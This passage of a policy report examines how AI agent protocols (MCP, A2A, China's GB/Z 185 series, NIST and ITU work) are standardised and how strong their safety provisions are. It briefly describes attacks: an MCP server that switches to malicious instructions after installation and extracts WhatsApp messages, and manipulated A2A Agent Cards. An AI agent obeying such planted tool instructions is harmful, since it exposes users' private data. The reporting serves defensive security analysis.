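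Some overlap might be useful because the semantic group wants communication between agents to be "accountable" and could take up the ownership question if the IETF's groups do not. However, a W3C community group cannot by itself turn the reports it publishes into W3C standards.

The proponents' choice of the IETF is harder to explain as a search for weak rules. Jennings told the Vienna session that some uses of agents might not be possible with reasonable security today, and that he wanted protection well beyond current practice. He gave the IETF's rigour on security and privacy as a reason to do the work there. One remark at a public meeting is modest evidence of motive, and the proponents also had other reasons. Lionel Morand of Huawei pointed out that the design builds on IETF protocols, and Jennings had written in January that standards from a body like the IETF usually reach further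 than one company's work.

All of these reasons fit Lerner and Tirole's prediction that the sponsor of a proposal with uncertain appeal will choose a demanding body. Unlike MCP and A2A, a new session protocol from network companies had no existing users, so its sponsors stood to gain more from the IETF's reputation. A sponsor that wanted easy approval could have set up a project at an industry foundation and published within months. There was no obvious alternative that was stricter than the IETF and had the same expertise in internet protocols.

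The IETF's scopes have not yet bound any company, and it has not finished a protocol whose requirements could be compared with a stricter text. In its August draft for DAWN, the IETF planned to submit a protocol for approval in December 2027. Companies that deploy agents before then will mostly have to rely on whatever safeguards the maintainers of MCP and A2A have provided.

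## MCP and A2A: agent protocols adopted before formal standardisation

Developers were building on the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Agent2Agent (A2A) while IETF participants debated charters. MCP connects AI applications to tools such as calendars and booking sites, and A2A lets one agent give work to another. Both protocols spread without approval from any formal standards body. They are a good test of lock-in because their designers left out some protections at the start and the maintainers have since had chances to add them.

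### One request from user to tool

An MCP connection links a client, which is part of the AI application, to a server, which is a program that offers one or more tools. Suppose an employee asks an assistant to book four rooms at a Lisbon hotel that runs an MCP server. The hotel and its tool are invented, but the messages follow Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the protocol version dated 28 July 2026.

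1. The client sends a `tools/list` request. The server returns the name of each tool, a description and the inputs it needs, which here are a city, dates and a number of rooms.
2. The client gives this list to the language model. The model picks the booking tool and fills in the inputs, including the number 4.
3. The client can show these inputs to the employee and ask for confirmation.
4. The client sends a `tools/call` request. If the server requires a login, the request carries an access token, a string of characters that proves what the employee has allowed.
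5. The server checks the inputs and makes the booking. It can also reply that it needs something more, such as agreement to the price, and the client then repeats the call with the answer attached.
6. The server returns the result to the client, which passes it to the model, and the assistant tells the employee.

If the model misreads the request and enters 40 rooms, steps 3 and 5 are the only chances to catch the mistake before the hotel takes the booking.

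With A2A, the hotel would offer an agent instead of a tool. The agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that describes what it can do, where to reach it and how to log in. The employee's assistant reads the card and sends a message, and the hotel's agent opens a task with its own identifier and status. The assistant can follow the task, cancel it, or wait for the finished result. The hotel doesn't have to reveal which model or tools its agent uses. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* that this secrecy appeals to companies but makes it harder to find out what went wrong and who is liable.

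### From company projects to a shared foundation

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. Google followed with A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. Google argued that neutral management would keep the protocol independent of any one vendor, and Techzine expected the move to speed up adoption. IBM merged a competing protocol into A2A that August, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026).

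The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), a newer body within the Linux Foundation, launched in December 2025. Anthropic donated MCP as one of its founding projects. AAIF took in A2A on 17 August 2026 (Axios, *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*, 2026). By then it had 247 member organisations, and the newest included Alibaba, Visa and Wells Fargo (Linux Foundation, *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members*, 2026).

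A group of Core Maintainers reviews proposed changes to MCP and helps decide which ones enter the next version. Anyone can bring an idea to a working group, but a formal proposal needs a working group or the Core Maintainers to sponsor it. Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) schedules two versions a year, starting on 30 March 2027. A2A's maintainers debate changes in their own technical steering meetings.

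MCP appears to be far more widely used than A2A. Its main software kits had close to half a billion downloads a month in July 2026, according to the release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million, four times as many as at the start of the year. These figures overstate the number of users, because automated systems often download a kit again each time they build or test a program. But repeat downloads alone would not easily explain a fourfold rise in seven months.

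AAIF counts more than 150 organisations supporting A2A. Huawei uses it to connect its phone assistant to other companies' apps, and WeChat is connecting to such assistants so that users can send messages and start calls through them. But A2A is scarce on the open internet. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) probed 36.1 million domains and found 310 public Agent Cards. Companies may keep many more cards private, but if few agents run by unrelated organisations depend on A2A yet, its maintainers should find it easier to change than MCP.

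### How a small lead becomes permanent

The economic historian Paul David made lock-in famous in 1985 with the example of the QWERTY keyboard. Offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, and typists learned the layout because offices had the machines. Other economists later disputed David's view that a better keyboard had lost. In 1989 the economist Brian Arthur modelled lock-in mathematically using increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes more useful to each adopter as others adopt it.

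A small version of Arthur's model shows how this works. Developers arrive one at a time and choose between two protocols, Fast, which never requires a user's confirmation, and Strict, which always does. Half of the developers value Fast at 10 points and Strict at 6, and the other half value Strict at 10 and Fast at 6. Each developer who has already adopted a protocol adds one point to its value for everybody.

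At first, the developers all follow their own taste. Suppose six of the first seven happen to prefer Fast. The next developer prefers Strict but picks Fast, because Fast is now worth 6 + 6 = 12 points and Strict only 10 + 1 = 11. Every later developer also picks Fast. After 100 developers have chosen, Fast has 99 users and Strict has one, although about half of the developers would have picked Strict if the two had been equally popular. Strict would then need more than 94 extra points to win over the next developer who prefers it.

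If the two protocols start together, each has a 50% chance of winning. But if three developers adopt Fast before Strict exists, Fast's chance rises to 80%, because it needs a net gain of two more developers to reach the decisive lead of five, while Strict needs a net gain of eight.

MCP had a head start of this kind, and each new server makes it more useful to companies that build clients. But the model leaves out developers' ability to support both protocols, which reduces the larger one's advantage. It also leaves out changes to the protocols themselves. Fast stays lax in the example only because nobody can rewrite it. MCP's maintainers can rewrite MCP, so even an unbeatable lead would not by itself make its safety provisions permanent.

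### Mandatory, recommended and optional protections

The table compares MCP's version of July 2026 with A2A's first stable version, 1.0, from March 2026.

| Protection | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication: checking who is calling | Optional, as part of authorisation | Mandatory, in the way the Agent Card declares |
| Authorisation: limiting what the caller may do | Servers must have "proper access controls", but MCP's own method is optional | Left largely to the server |
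| User consent before an action | Recommended | An agent can pause a task to ask for approval |
| Signed descriptions | No signature on tools; clients must not trust a tool's stated behaviour unless they trust its server | Signing is optional; checking signatures is recommended |
| Logging for audit | Recommended for clients | No complete audit trail guaranteed |

MCP's requirement that servers have proper access controls is loose enough that the owner of a public weather tool could argue for having none. The rules are stricter for servers that adopt MCP's own method of access control. MCP's October 2026 draft requires such a server to check that every token was issued for it and to reject all others. A hotel's server must therefore reject a token issued for an employee's calendar.

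A2A's rule on authentication is firmer. *A2A Protocol*, a summary of version 1.0, quotes the requirement that servers "MUST authenticate every incoming request". But the same sentence bases this requirement on what the server's own card declares, so a server that declares a weak method only has to apply that method.

Consent is the hardest protection to make mandatory. MCP's original text stated that applications must get a user's explicit consent before running any tool, but this "must" was in lower case, in a list of principles. The rules on tools use a capitalised "SHOULD". NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a security review by the American signals intelligence agency, quotes the maintainers admitting that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level." The maintainers have a point, because the hotel's server receives the same message whether the employee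 approved four rooms, approved forty without reading, or never saw a question.

A2A handles approval differently. An agent that needs permission can move its task into a waiting state and explain what it needs. If the client is also an agent, it can pass the question up the chain until it reaches someone who can answer. Ghumare (2026) notes in *A2A v1.0* that entering the waiting state does not authorise anything, and that approval given once does not cover later messages in the same task. These limits are sensible, but the agent still decides when to ask for approval.

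A signature on an Agent Card protects against an attacker who copies a trusted card and changes only the address, so that work meant for the original agent goes to the attacker. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes this assurance as a baseline that applies only where agents "elect to sign". A valid signature shows only that the card has not changed since the key's owner signed it, so the client still has to decide whether to trust that owner with the work.

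### What the maintainers changed after adoption

MCP's maintainers have closed some of its early gaps, which suggests that lock-in is not strong. The first version had no method of authorisation, and the maintainers added one in March 2025. Since mid-2025 they have also required tokens tied to a single server, according to *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook*.

The July 2026 version of MCP tightened authorisation in six ways. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes them as established practice applied to agents. One of them fixes a weakness that arises when a client uses several login services. If an attacker runs one of those services, they could trick the client into sending a one-time code from a legitimate service to the wrong address, and then use the code to get in. Login services should now put their name on each response, and clients must compare that name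 with the one they recorded earlier. The maintainers expect to make the name mandatory in a later version.

The maintainers added this strict requirement after hundreds of millions of downloads, which is evidence against lock-in. They were also willing to break existing software. In the same version, they removed sessions, in which a server remembers a client from one request to the next, because developers wanted servers that were easier to run at a large scale. A2A's version 1.0 also broke every program that read the earlier message format.

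Other provisions hardly changed. Authorisation was optional in June 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025) and was still optional in October 2026. The maintainers improved how it works but left each server to decide whether to use it. Human approval has been a recommendation since the first version, and nothing in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) makes it compulsory. The new version makes approval easier to build, because a server can now hold back an action until the client sends an answer. A manager at the database company Supabase said its tools would use this to confirm queries that would delete data. However, the server has no way to check whether the answer came from a person or a program.

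The July version marks MCP's logging feature for removal but still recommends that clients record tool use for audits. The feature mostly carried technical messages from servers, and the maintainers point developers to established logging tools instead. A2A's maintainers added a field for signatures in July 2025 and specified exactly how to produce and check them in version 1.0, but they don't require anyone to sign.

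Lock-in is not a very convincing explanation for the remaining gaps. Maintainers who could remove sessions could probably also have made authorisation compulsory for tools that handle private data. The difference is that large adopters asked for sessions to be removed. There are also legitimate reasons to keep some recommendations optional, because an agent that sorts files overnight has no human to ask and a public timetable needs no login. Better evidence of lock-in would be a mandatory rule that the maintainers agreed was right but rejected because it would break too many products.

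### What deployed servers do

Publishing a new version of a specification does not update servers that are already running. MCP's policy also requires at least twelve months between announcing a feature's removal and removing it, which helps developers but keeps old designs in use. If there is lock-in, it probably comes more from the installed software than from the specification.

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026), the largest such study, covers about 7,970 live servers found through security search engines. Of these, 40.55% let anyone use their tools without logging in. The study also examined 119 servers that used OAuth, on which MCP's authorisation method is based, and found at least one flaw in each. Nine of the flaws received entries in the public register of software vulnerabilities.

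An open server may offer only public information, so 40% is not the share of dangerous servers. The researchers could test only these 119 servers, which may not be typical. The study also dates from May 2026, before the July version. Still, the same result in all 119 suggests that developers struggle to apply the rules correctly, and stricter wording in the specification would not solve that.

Hosting companies may have more influence on security than the specification does. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) compares servers on the hosting platform Smithery with servers elsewhere. None of the Smithery servers accepted visitors without a login, compared with 35% of the others. The 35% figure is uncertain because it appears to represent only seven of about 20 servers. Authorisation was optional in the June 2025 specification, although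 the paper treats Smithery's practice as compliance with a mandate in it. Smithery's default was therefore stricter than the protocol, and developers who used the platform got the protection without having to choose it.

In its review, the NSA finds similar weaknesses in approval and logging. Some applications ask users for consent when they connect to a server but not when the server later changes what it does. In one demonstration, a malicious server showed harmless instructions at installation, then switched to harmful ones after its second use and extracted a user's WhatsApp messages. A rule requiring consent only at connection would not have stopped this. Many MCP implementations also keep no logs, or record too little to reconstruct an incident.

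For A2A, *We Have All the Cards* identifies ten ways to manipulate an Agent Card, such as exaggerating an agent's abilities so that other agents choose it. The researchers also built an automated checker, which in its best configuration caught 97.0% of the attacks they planted in real cards and wrongly flagged 1.7% of harmless ones. Unlike a signature check, such a checker can spot a suspicious claim in a correctly signed card.

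### Speed or avoidance

Neither Anthropic nor Google seems to have taken its protocol away from a stricter standards body. When Anthropic released MCP in 2024, the IETF had no working group on agent communication, and no stricter specification existed. MCP reached its fifth version in the time an IETF standard commonly takes to complete.

The choice of a permanent home for MCP looks more like forum shopping. By December 2025 IETF participants were already holding side meetings on agents, and Anthropic could have offered MCP to them. The IETF would have wanted control over later changes, whereas the foundation let the existing maintainers carry on. This fits Lerner and Tirole's prediction that the sponsor of an already popular technology will pick a friendly body, but it fits a wish for speed equally well. Xiong and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, give another reason for creating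 AAIF, to stop companies from building incompatible systems.

Both protocols take much of their security from the IETF, which is some evidence against the suspicion that the companies behind them were trying to escape its rigour. MCP's authorisation method combines several of the IETF's OAuth specifications, and A2A's signatures follow two more IETF documents. But the companies kept the decision about which parts to make compulsory. That decision matters most to outsiders, such as a hotel trying to trace the owner of an agent that has caused problems, because the maintainers have less reason to listen to them than to the companies that install the software.

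### What a formal body could still change

In Vienna, Pallagatti asked why the MCP and A2A maintainers would rebuild on the IETF's session protocol. The question became harder to answer five days later, when MCP dropped sessions altogether. A server that has to remember a customer's basket, for example, now gives the client a reference number, which the model sends back with the next request. A2A still has long-running tasks that a client can follow and cancel, so its maintainers might have more use for the IETF's protocol, but they would have to replace something that already works for them.

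Improving the parts that MCP and A2A already borrow is more promising. The IETF wrote the rule on naming the login service years before MCP adopted it, and the maintainers could adopt later improvements to OAuth in the same way. IETF participants can also write additions that agents may use alongside a protocol. For example, *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026) would let an agent prove its identity cryptographically over A2A while revealing only selected details about itself. However, such an addition protects only the agents that adopt it, a weakness that A2A's optional signatures already have.

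The Linux Foundation could also submit either protocol to ISO and IEC through their procedure for specifications from outside consortia. National bodies might then ask for mandatory consent or logging. The maintainers would not have to add those changes to their own version, and developers would probably keep following the version their software kits support. Governments could then end up citing a stricter text than the one products use.

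### The case for open-source practice

Defenders of the foundations argue, with good reason, that a quick, public process finds and fixes flaws sooner than a committee does. When researchers discovered that attackers could run their own code through MCP Inspector, a program for testing servers, its developers fixed the hole in version 0.14.1. The researchers who tested the 119 OAuth servers reported their findings without needing a seat on a committee. In January 2026 CoSAI, an industry security coalition, approved *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), which covers areas where the protocol itself may need to change, and by July the maintainers had released stricter rules on authorisation. Companies were already connecting agents to their databases in 2025, so a standard from a slower body would have been of little use to them, however good it was.

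MCP's new schedule keeps much of this speed. Proposals that miss a deadline wait about six months for the next version. Maintainers can still add critical security fixes in the final month before a release.

The argument for openness is strongest for bugs, where everyone agrees that the software is wrong and someone is there to repair it. But the NSA warns that many popular MCP servers no longer have active maintainers, so a public fix may never reach them. In May 2026, eighteen months after MCP's release, it also judged that the protocol's spread had "outpaced the development of its security model". Openness helps less when the specification leaves out a safety requirement. Anyone can read that user approval is only recommended, but a researcher can't report that as a vulnerability and expect a fix, because software that skips approval still complies with the specification.

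## China, the United States and the ITU's work on AI agents

Governments can also write rules for agents, regardless of what the maintainers of MCP and A2A leave optional. In June 2026, China published seven national documents on connecting agents. Two weeks later, the ITU announced a group on trust in agents. In November, the United States asked the ITU's main conference, in Doha, to restrict the agency's work on AI. If governments are using strategic inconsistency to undermine one another's rules, it is likely to appear in these disputes.

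### China's seven documents

The series, numbered GB/Z 185-2026, introduces a set of Agent Interconnection Protocols. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026), from a project that tracks Chinese standards on behalf of European organisations, reports that China's standards administration presented the series on 26 June. Zhu Meina, an official there, said it was meant to connect isolated agents, make them easier to trace and lower the cost of innovation. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) gives as another reason that MCP and A2A had not produced a consensus and did not fully meet industry's needs.

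Suppose a traveller's agent books a hotel room through the hotel's agent, and both follow the Chinese series. Going by the ministry's explanation, the booking would work roughly like this:

1. Each agent registers with an identity service. The service verifies the agent, opens an account for it, assigns it a code that no other agent has, and issues credentials.
2. The hotel's agent registers a description of what it can do.
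3. The traveller's agent finds the hotel's agent through a discovery service.
4. The two agents check each other's credentials. They "shall complete mutual identity authentication before any interaction".
5. They arrange the booking. If the hotel's agent needs an outside tool, such as a payment service, it calls the tool in a standard format, and its credentials determine what it may use.

The identity service can later suspend an agent or revoke its registration.

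Step 4 is stricter than MCP, which leaves authorisation optional, and A2A, which lets a server declare a weak method. It is also hard to skip, because an agent without valid credentials can't start the conversation. The Chinese drafters have made a safety duty a condition of connecting, so it is in companies' own interest to comply.

The identity code could also help identify an agent's owner, a problem that no IETF working group had clearly taken on. If an agent booked forty rooms by mistake, the hotel could give the agent's code to the identity service three months later and ask who had registered it. That would work only if the service kept its records and was willing to share them with a hotel. The ministry's explanation does not address either condition, and it does not mention any duty to ask the traveller before making such a booking.

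The same register could be dangerous, because whoever controls it could suspend a journalist's research agent as easily as a fraudster's. China Daily/Xinhua's *Govt policy moves from past week* (2026) lists "full-process traceability" among the benefits of the series. Whether traceability protects people or exposes them depends on who may consult the records and on what grounds, which a technical document can't settle by itself.

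### From guidance to obligation

The letters GB/Z mark a guiding technical document, which companies are free to ignore. For now, the "shall" in step 4 applies only to companies that choose to follow the series. But the standards administration plans to make the part on identity codes mandatory after pilot projects test it. SESEC warns that all agents operating in China may soon need a code. The administration has also promised standards on auditing agents and on trading between them, but has not made clear whether those will be mandatory.

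Some likely users of the standards helped to write them. *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* (Ma, 2026) lists Huawei and Tsinghua University among more than 30 organisations that drafted the series, while the ministry counts over 70 companies. Huawei, Tsinghua and China Telecom were also among the first pilot users, chosen in December 2025. In May 2026 three government departments called for wider use of the agent standards. China could therefore make a voluntary standard mandatory faster than Britain did with its code for consumer products.

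SESEC considers it "highly likely" that China will propose its agent protocols to ISO, IEC and the ITU once they have matured at home, but it reports no such proposal so far. The forecast fits Chinese policy. A 2024 government guide to AI standards, hosted by China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM), set a target of helping to write at least 20 international standards by 2026. The English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the "internationalization" of standards among the guide's aims.

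Trade law gives China another reason to seek international approval of the identity rules. If ISO or the ITU adopted them, a Chinese regulation based on them would be easier to defend at the WTO, provided that WTO rules on technical barriers to trade cover online agents at all.

There is also a good practical argument for an international standard on identity. If every country had its own register and wanted to recognise the others' codes, each pair of countries would need an agreement. For n countries that is n(n − 1)/2 agreements, so 5 countries would need 10 and 20 would need 190. A shared format would avoid most of that work, whichever body wrote it.

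### NIST's plans

In February 2026 the American government, through NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST wants agents that people can trust to act securely on their behalf and that work with one another. It plans to support industry-led standards, encourage open-source protocols, and research agents' security and identity. It also wants the United States to lead in international standards bodies, and it presented the initiative as a way to keep the country ahead in the technology.

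NIST's cybersecurity centre separately asked for comments on a project about agents inside companies. The project would apply existing methods, including OAuth, to identify an agent, limit what it may do, record its actions and link them to the person who authorised them. These aims overlap a good deal with China's. The main difference is who would run the system, since NIST starts from methods companies already use and does not propose a national register.

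NIST's guidance is voluntary, and its February plans contained no requirements that could be compared with China's. The plans could still matter later, because Texas has already written one of NIST's AI documents into law.

### What the ITU has started

Two ITU-T study groups began technical reports on agents in early 2026. In February, ITU's *LS/o on initiation of new Technical Report YSTR.NGNe-AC* (2026) announced a report on how networks should evolve to support communication between agents. In March, ITU's *LS/o on the initiation of new Technical Report QSTR.ACC* (2026) announced one on the signalling and protocols agents would need to work together. Technical reports give information and do not set requirements. Only ITU members can read the documents, so outsiders can't check who proposed the work.

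The March notice went to the IETF, the mobile-phone standards body 3GPP and other ITU groups. That is a better start than New IP had, because New IP's sponsors never formally submitted their idea to the IETF. Notifying other bodies gives their engineers a chance to object early, though it doesn't settle who should do the work.

A third study group, which handles security, is more important for safety. It is developing standards on threats to agents, trust, and identity, according to ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026). On 9 July the ITU (2026) announced a focus group on "Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI", which will contribute to this work. The focus group is to develop ways to show who an agent is and whether it behaves reliably, and to keep "meaningful human control" over payments and critical infrastructure. It plans to produce definitions, system designs,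 methods for finding agents, and security benchmarks for assessing them continuously. It is due to meet first in Paris in November 2026 and then in Geneva in January 2027.

Any interested expert may join the focus group, including specialists in policy and law. This partly answers the complaint that nobody at ITU meetings on facial recognition understood human rights, although campaigners still have to find the time and money to attend. A focus group can't approve a standard, so the security study group would have to turn its ideas into one, and a government could block a text with regulatory implications.

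| Work | Who an agent is | Human control | Force at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's GB/Z 185 series | A unique code from a registration service, checked before agents interact | Limits on access; the ministry mentions no duty to ask the user | Guidance, with the identity-code part due to become mandatory |
| NIST's initiative and identity project | Existing identity methods applied to agents | Limits on authority and a link to the person who gave it | Voluntary |
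| ITU focus group | Shared frameworks and credentials for people and agents | Intended for payments and critical infrastructure | None until a study group writes a standard |
| IETF groups | Credentials for running programs | Confirmation by the user, in the July draft charter | No finished agent standard |

The bodies overlap more than the table shows. Arnaud Taddei, who chairs the ITU's security study group, took part in the IETF's agentproto session in Vienna. Engineers from Huawei and China Mobile presented DAWN at the same IETF meeting, while Chinese officials were promoting the national series. People who work in several bodies can spread good ideas between them, but they can also propose the same idea to each body until one accepts it. Outsiders can't easily tell which they are doing.

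### Resolution 214 and the American proposal

The ITU's main conference meets every four years to set the agency's direction. In 2022 it adopted *Resolution 214*, which directs the ITU to work on AI "within its mandate and core competencies". Under the resolution, the ITU should use AI to make telecommunications more efficient, help to build networks that support AI, and share information and advice, particularly with developing countries. The resolution doesn't mention AI governance, regulation or ethics, so it neither authorises nor forbids work on them.

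The ITU's activities grew well beyond network efficiency. By March 2026 it counted over 470 AI standards and related publications, finished or in development. It ran a course on AI governance that drew participants from 33 countries to its Geneva session. It also helped run the UN's new scientific panel on AI and its global talks on AI governance. The Secretary-General had also asked for more money for AI work.

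The United States sought to change this in Addendum 10 to its *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026). The ITU posted the addendum on 25 October, fifteen days before the conference opened. CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, an opinion piece by Anthony Rutkowski, says the addendum would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", remove references to shared concerns, and prohibit ITU work that supports AI governance, regulation and ethics. Rutkowski wanted to keep the existing resolution, so he had a reason to stress the most drastic parts.

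The United States was trying to rewrite a resolution it had helped create. The 2022 text combined a joint proposal from the United States and Canada with a European one. Five other proposals to amend it were submitted in Doha, by African states, European states, Arab states, Australia, and China together with India and Viet Nam. CircleID calls all five modest.

The prohibition would have made the ITU's course on AI governance hard to continue. The two technical reports on networks probably could have continued, since they concern protocols. The focus group on trust is a less clear case, because one government could call a rule on human control over payments a security measure and another could call it regulation. Opponents could use a vague ban to challenge each new project.

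ITU's *Resolution 101* (2024), which its standards assembly adopted in New Delhi, also gives ITU-T its own mandate for AI. The Doha conference ranks above that assembly, so a ban adopted in Doha would probably have prevailed over the resolution.

The change of name could also have mattered. According to AFP's *Trump rejects international regulation of AI* (2026), Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the American government would use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and hoped that other countries would follow. Researchers normally use the new term for systems far more capable than people. In that sense, a resolution about "super intelligence" would not cover an agent that books hotel rooms, though the United States may have intended only a new label.

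### What the public can know about the outcome

The conference ended on 27 November without a public text of the revised resolutions. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that the ITU posted the provisional Final Acts that day but restricted them to authorised users. Of the 179 countries that attended, 158 signed. The other 21 may have had objections, or their delegates may have left early or lacked the power to sign.

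According to *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026), ITU members agreed to promote the "secure and interoperable use of AI technologies", support international AI standards that make communications more efficient and resilient, and help developing countries build AI skills. *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (Arete News, 2026) describes the result as an expansion of the ITU's work on AI.

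The ITU therefore most likely still has a mandate to work on AI, including on standards. The published wording also suggests that the new name did not catch on, though this wording is a summary and may differ from the full text. It is unclear whether the members accepted a ban on governance, regulation and ethics. Gibson's list of priorities mentions none of these subjects in connection with AI, but the omission is equally consistent with the United States winning the ban, losing it, or trading it for a vaguer limit. The conference's chairman spoke of consensus, so a compromise is quite possible.

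The ITU published the Final Acts of its 2022 conference, so it will probably publish the new resolution too. Readers will need to compare it with the 2022 resolution, which did not mention governance, to see whether the new one rules it out.

### Why the United States objected

American officials had stated their general objections well before Doha. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved a 40-member scientific panel on AI, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against it (AP, 2026). The American diplomat Lauren Lovelace told the Assembly that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", according to Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*. She said the United States would not give up authority to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and would work with "like-minded nations" instead.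 She also complained about how the UN had chosen the panel. The ITU had reviewed the candidates, which may help explain why it became a target.

The worry about authoritarian influence has some basis. Chinese companies took both the facial-recognition draft and New IP to the ITU, and a Chinese official, Houlin Zhao, led the agency from 2015 to 2022. A global agent register modelled on China's could give governments a new way to watch and stop what people do online. But ITU members stopped both earlier proposals, and Zhao's successor, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, is American. If CircleID is right that China's joint proposal on Resolution 214 was modest, the American proposal was also poorly suited to the immediate threat.

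The wish to avoid international regulation explains the reported ban on ethics better than worry about Chinese influence does. A government worried only about Chinese influence could have asked the ITU to publish its drafts, name their sponsors and invite more human rights experts. The ban would hinder democratic governments as much as authoritarian ones.

The United States also chose a quick method. In its main submission to the conference, it asked for no change to the ITU's constitution and preferred to change policy through resolutions. Resolutions are easier to change than treaties, but the next conference can reverse those changes just as easily.

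### Why other states want the ITU involved

For many governments, the ITU's main attraction is its membership of 194 states, far more than take part fully in the ISO/IEC committee on AI. The Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) explains that only states can vote at the plenipotentiary conference, while companies and campaign groups attend as observers. A small country without a large AI company has the same vote at the ITU as the United States. It has little say at an industry foundation, and although it can send engineers to the IETF, it may have none to spare.

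That vote is more useful for blocking a proposal than for writing one. Drafting a standard takes experts who can attend many meetings, and the poorest countries have the fewest. These countries often ask for something more modest than new rules. At an ITU development conference in 2025, Egypt sponsored a resolution on AI that, according to iAfrica, promises technical help and training, particularly for developing countries. Egypt's delegates answered other governments' concerns and secured a consensus.

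Bogdan-Martin made a similar case when she opened the Doha conference. Xinhua's *Int'l telecom body chief urges cooperation to bridge digital divide* (2026) reports that she asked delegates to help countries deal with technologies advancing faster than institutions could adapt. The Vatican's delegation wanted the ITU to consider more than networks, and called for AI that serves people and for fair access to satellite resources, according to InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede defiende en la conferencia de la UIT en Doha* (2026).

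The Internet Society, which opposes a larger role for the ITU in running the internet, took a position between these governments and the United States. It supported ITU studies of AI that stay within the agency's technical remit and don't duplicate work elsewhere. This seems more sensible than a ban, because it would let the security group study agents' identity while leaving internet protocols to the IETF. States would still disagree about where the technical remit ends.

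### Choosing a weak venue and weakening a venue

A government that stops a standards body from working on a subject takes that option away from all of the body's members, whereas a company that takes its protocol to a lenient foundation leaves the stricter bodies open to everyone else. The harm from blocking work is also harder to see, because it leaves no text to examine. Critics can compare a lenient body's weak text with a stricter one, but if a body may not discuss human control of agents, it publishes nothing on the subject, and no one can say for certain what it would have required.

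The best argument for the American proposal, given the ITU's record on surveillance, is that weakening a venue can be right if it would otherwise produce a harmful standard. But a ban on addressing governance, regulation and ethics would serve that purpose badly. The ITU could have kept writing technical standards for surveillance cameras, while a member that wanted limits on their use might have been told that the subject was forbidden. Critics of the 2017 facial-recognition draft wanted more attention to people's rights, which the ban, as CircleID describes it, would have limited.

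The United States tried to stop the ITU from making certain rules at all. Strategic inconsistency describes this poorly, because the United States did not sponsor a conflicting rule at the ITU or cite one to change a rule elsewhere. NIST's work on agents doesn't fit the theory either, because it builds on protocols that companies already use and sets no rule that conflicts with the ITU's.

China comes closer to forum shopping. It wrote a national alternative to MCP and A2A after judging them inadequate, and a mandatory identity code could conflict with whatever the IETF or the ITU later decides. But it had not first lost a dispute over agents in another body, and there was no international standard on agents' identity to undermine. The evidence would be much stronger if China took its series of standards to the ITU after a defeat at the IETF, then cited the ITU's approval to demand changes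 at the IETF. Chinese engineers were still working inside the IETF in 2026, and their next steps will be easy to follow in its public records.

Neither government chose a weaker safety text over a stricter one. China's requirement for agents to authenticate each other is stricter than rival requirements, at least on paper. The Doha proposal endangered rules that the ITU had not yet written, which might have turned out strict, weak or unusable.

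### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also proposed its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang suggested it in July 2025 at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai, and China offered the city as its headquarters. Guey and colleagues treat the proposal as a case of competitive regime creation. If the United States kept the ITU away from AI governance, developing countries would have more reason to join an organisation in which China had greater influence.

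China already uses the Shanghai conference to start international texts. In July 2026, participants at a forum there began drafting guidelines on robots and other "embodied" AI in industry, according to the Shanghai government's *Global guidelines on industrial embodied intelligence drafting begins* (2026). Their subjects include autonomous planning and groups of agents working together, which overlap with the work of the ITU's focus group on embodied AI.

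A standard from a new organisation would start with less legal weight than one from the ITU, which EU law already recognises as an international standards body. China would therefore still have good reason to take a standard to the ITU or ISO if it wanted other countries to treat that standard as international.

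## Ways to divide the work and keep a minimum of safety

A new organisation in Shanghai would add to a field that standards experts already find crowded. The 50 experts Roberts and Ziosi interviewed described generally feeling overwhelmed by the number of documents available. Roberts and Ziosi would divide the work between formal standards bodies and faster groups, while ISO, IEC and the ITU prefer to coordinate through joint programmes. Governments could go further by setting a legal minimum for safety, recognising one another's standards, or putting one body in charge.

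### What the experts reported

Roberts and Ziosi used bias in language models as their case study because it is a fairly mature subject that newer AI has made harder. Many products are built on the same model, so its biases can spread to all of them. They interviewed people who write standards, work at competing institutions, or use standards in government and business. ISO funded the research, which matters because they conclude that ISO should keep an important role, though they also criticise it at length. They caution that one case can't represent all of AI.

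Adoption of formal standards is low partly because of competing documents from groups such as the Frontier Model Forum (an industry consortium), MLCommons (which publishes standard tests called benchmarks), and government AI safety institutes. These groups work faster than ISO and more closely with AI developers.

Interviewees also explained how a large company can gain influence at ISO, where each country has one vote. A company with offices in ten countries can place an employee on each country's national committee, so ten delegations may arrive with similar views. One interviewee said that large technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil-society experts struggle to find five. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable in the process. Delegations from poorer countries are smaller and often abstain.

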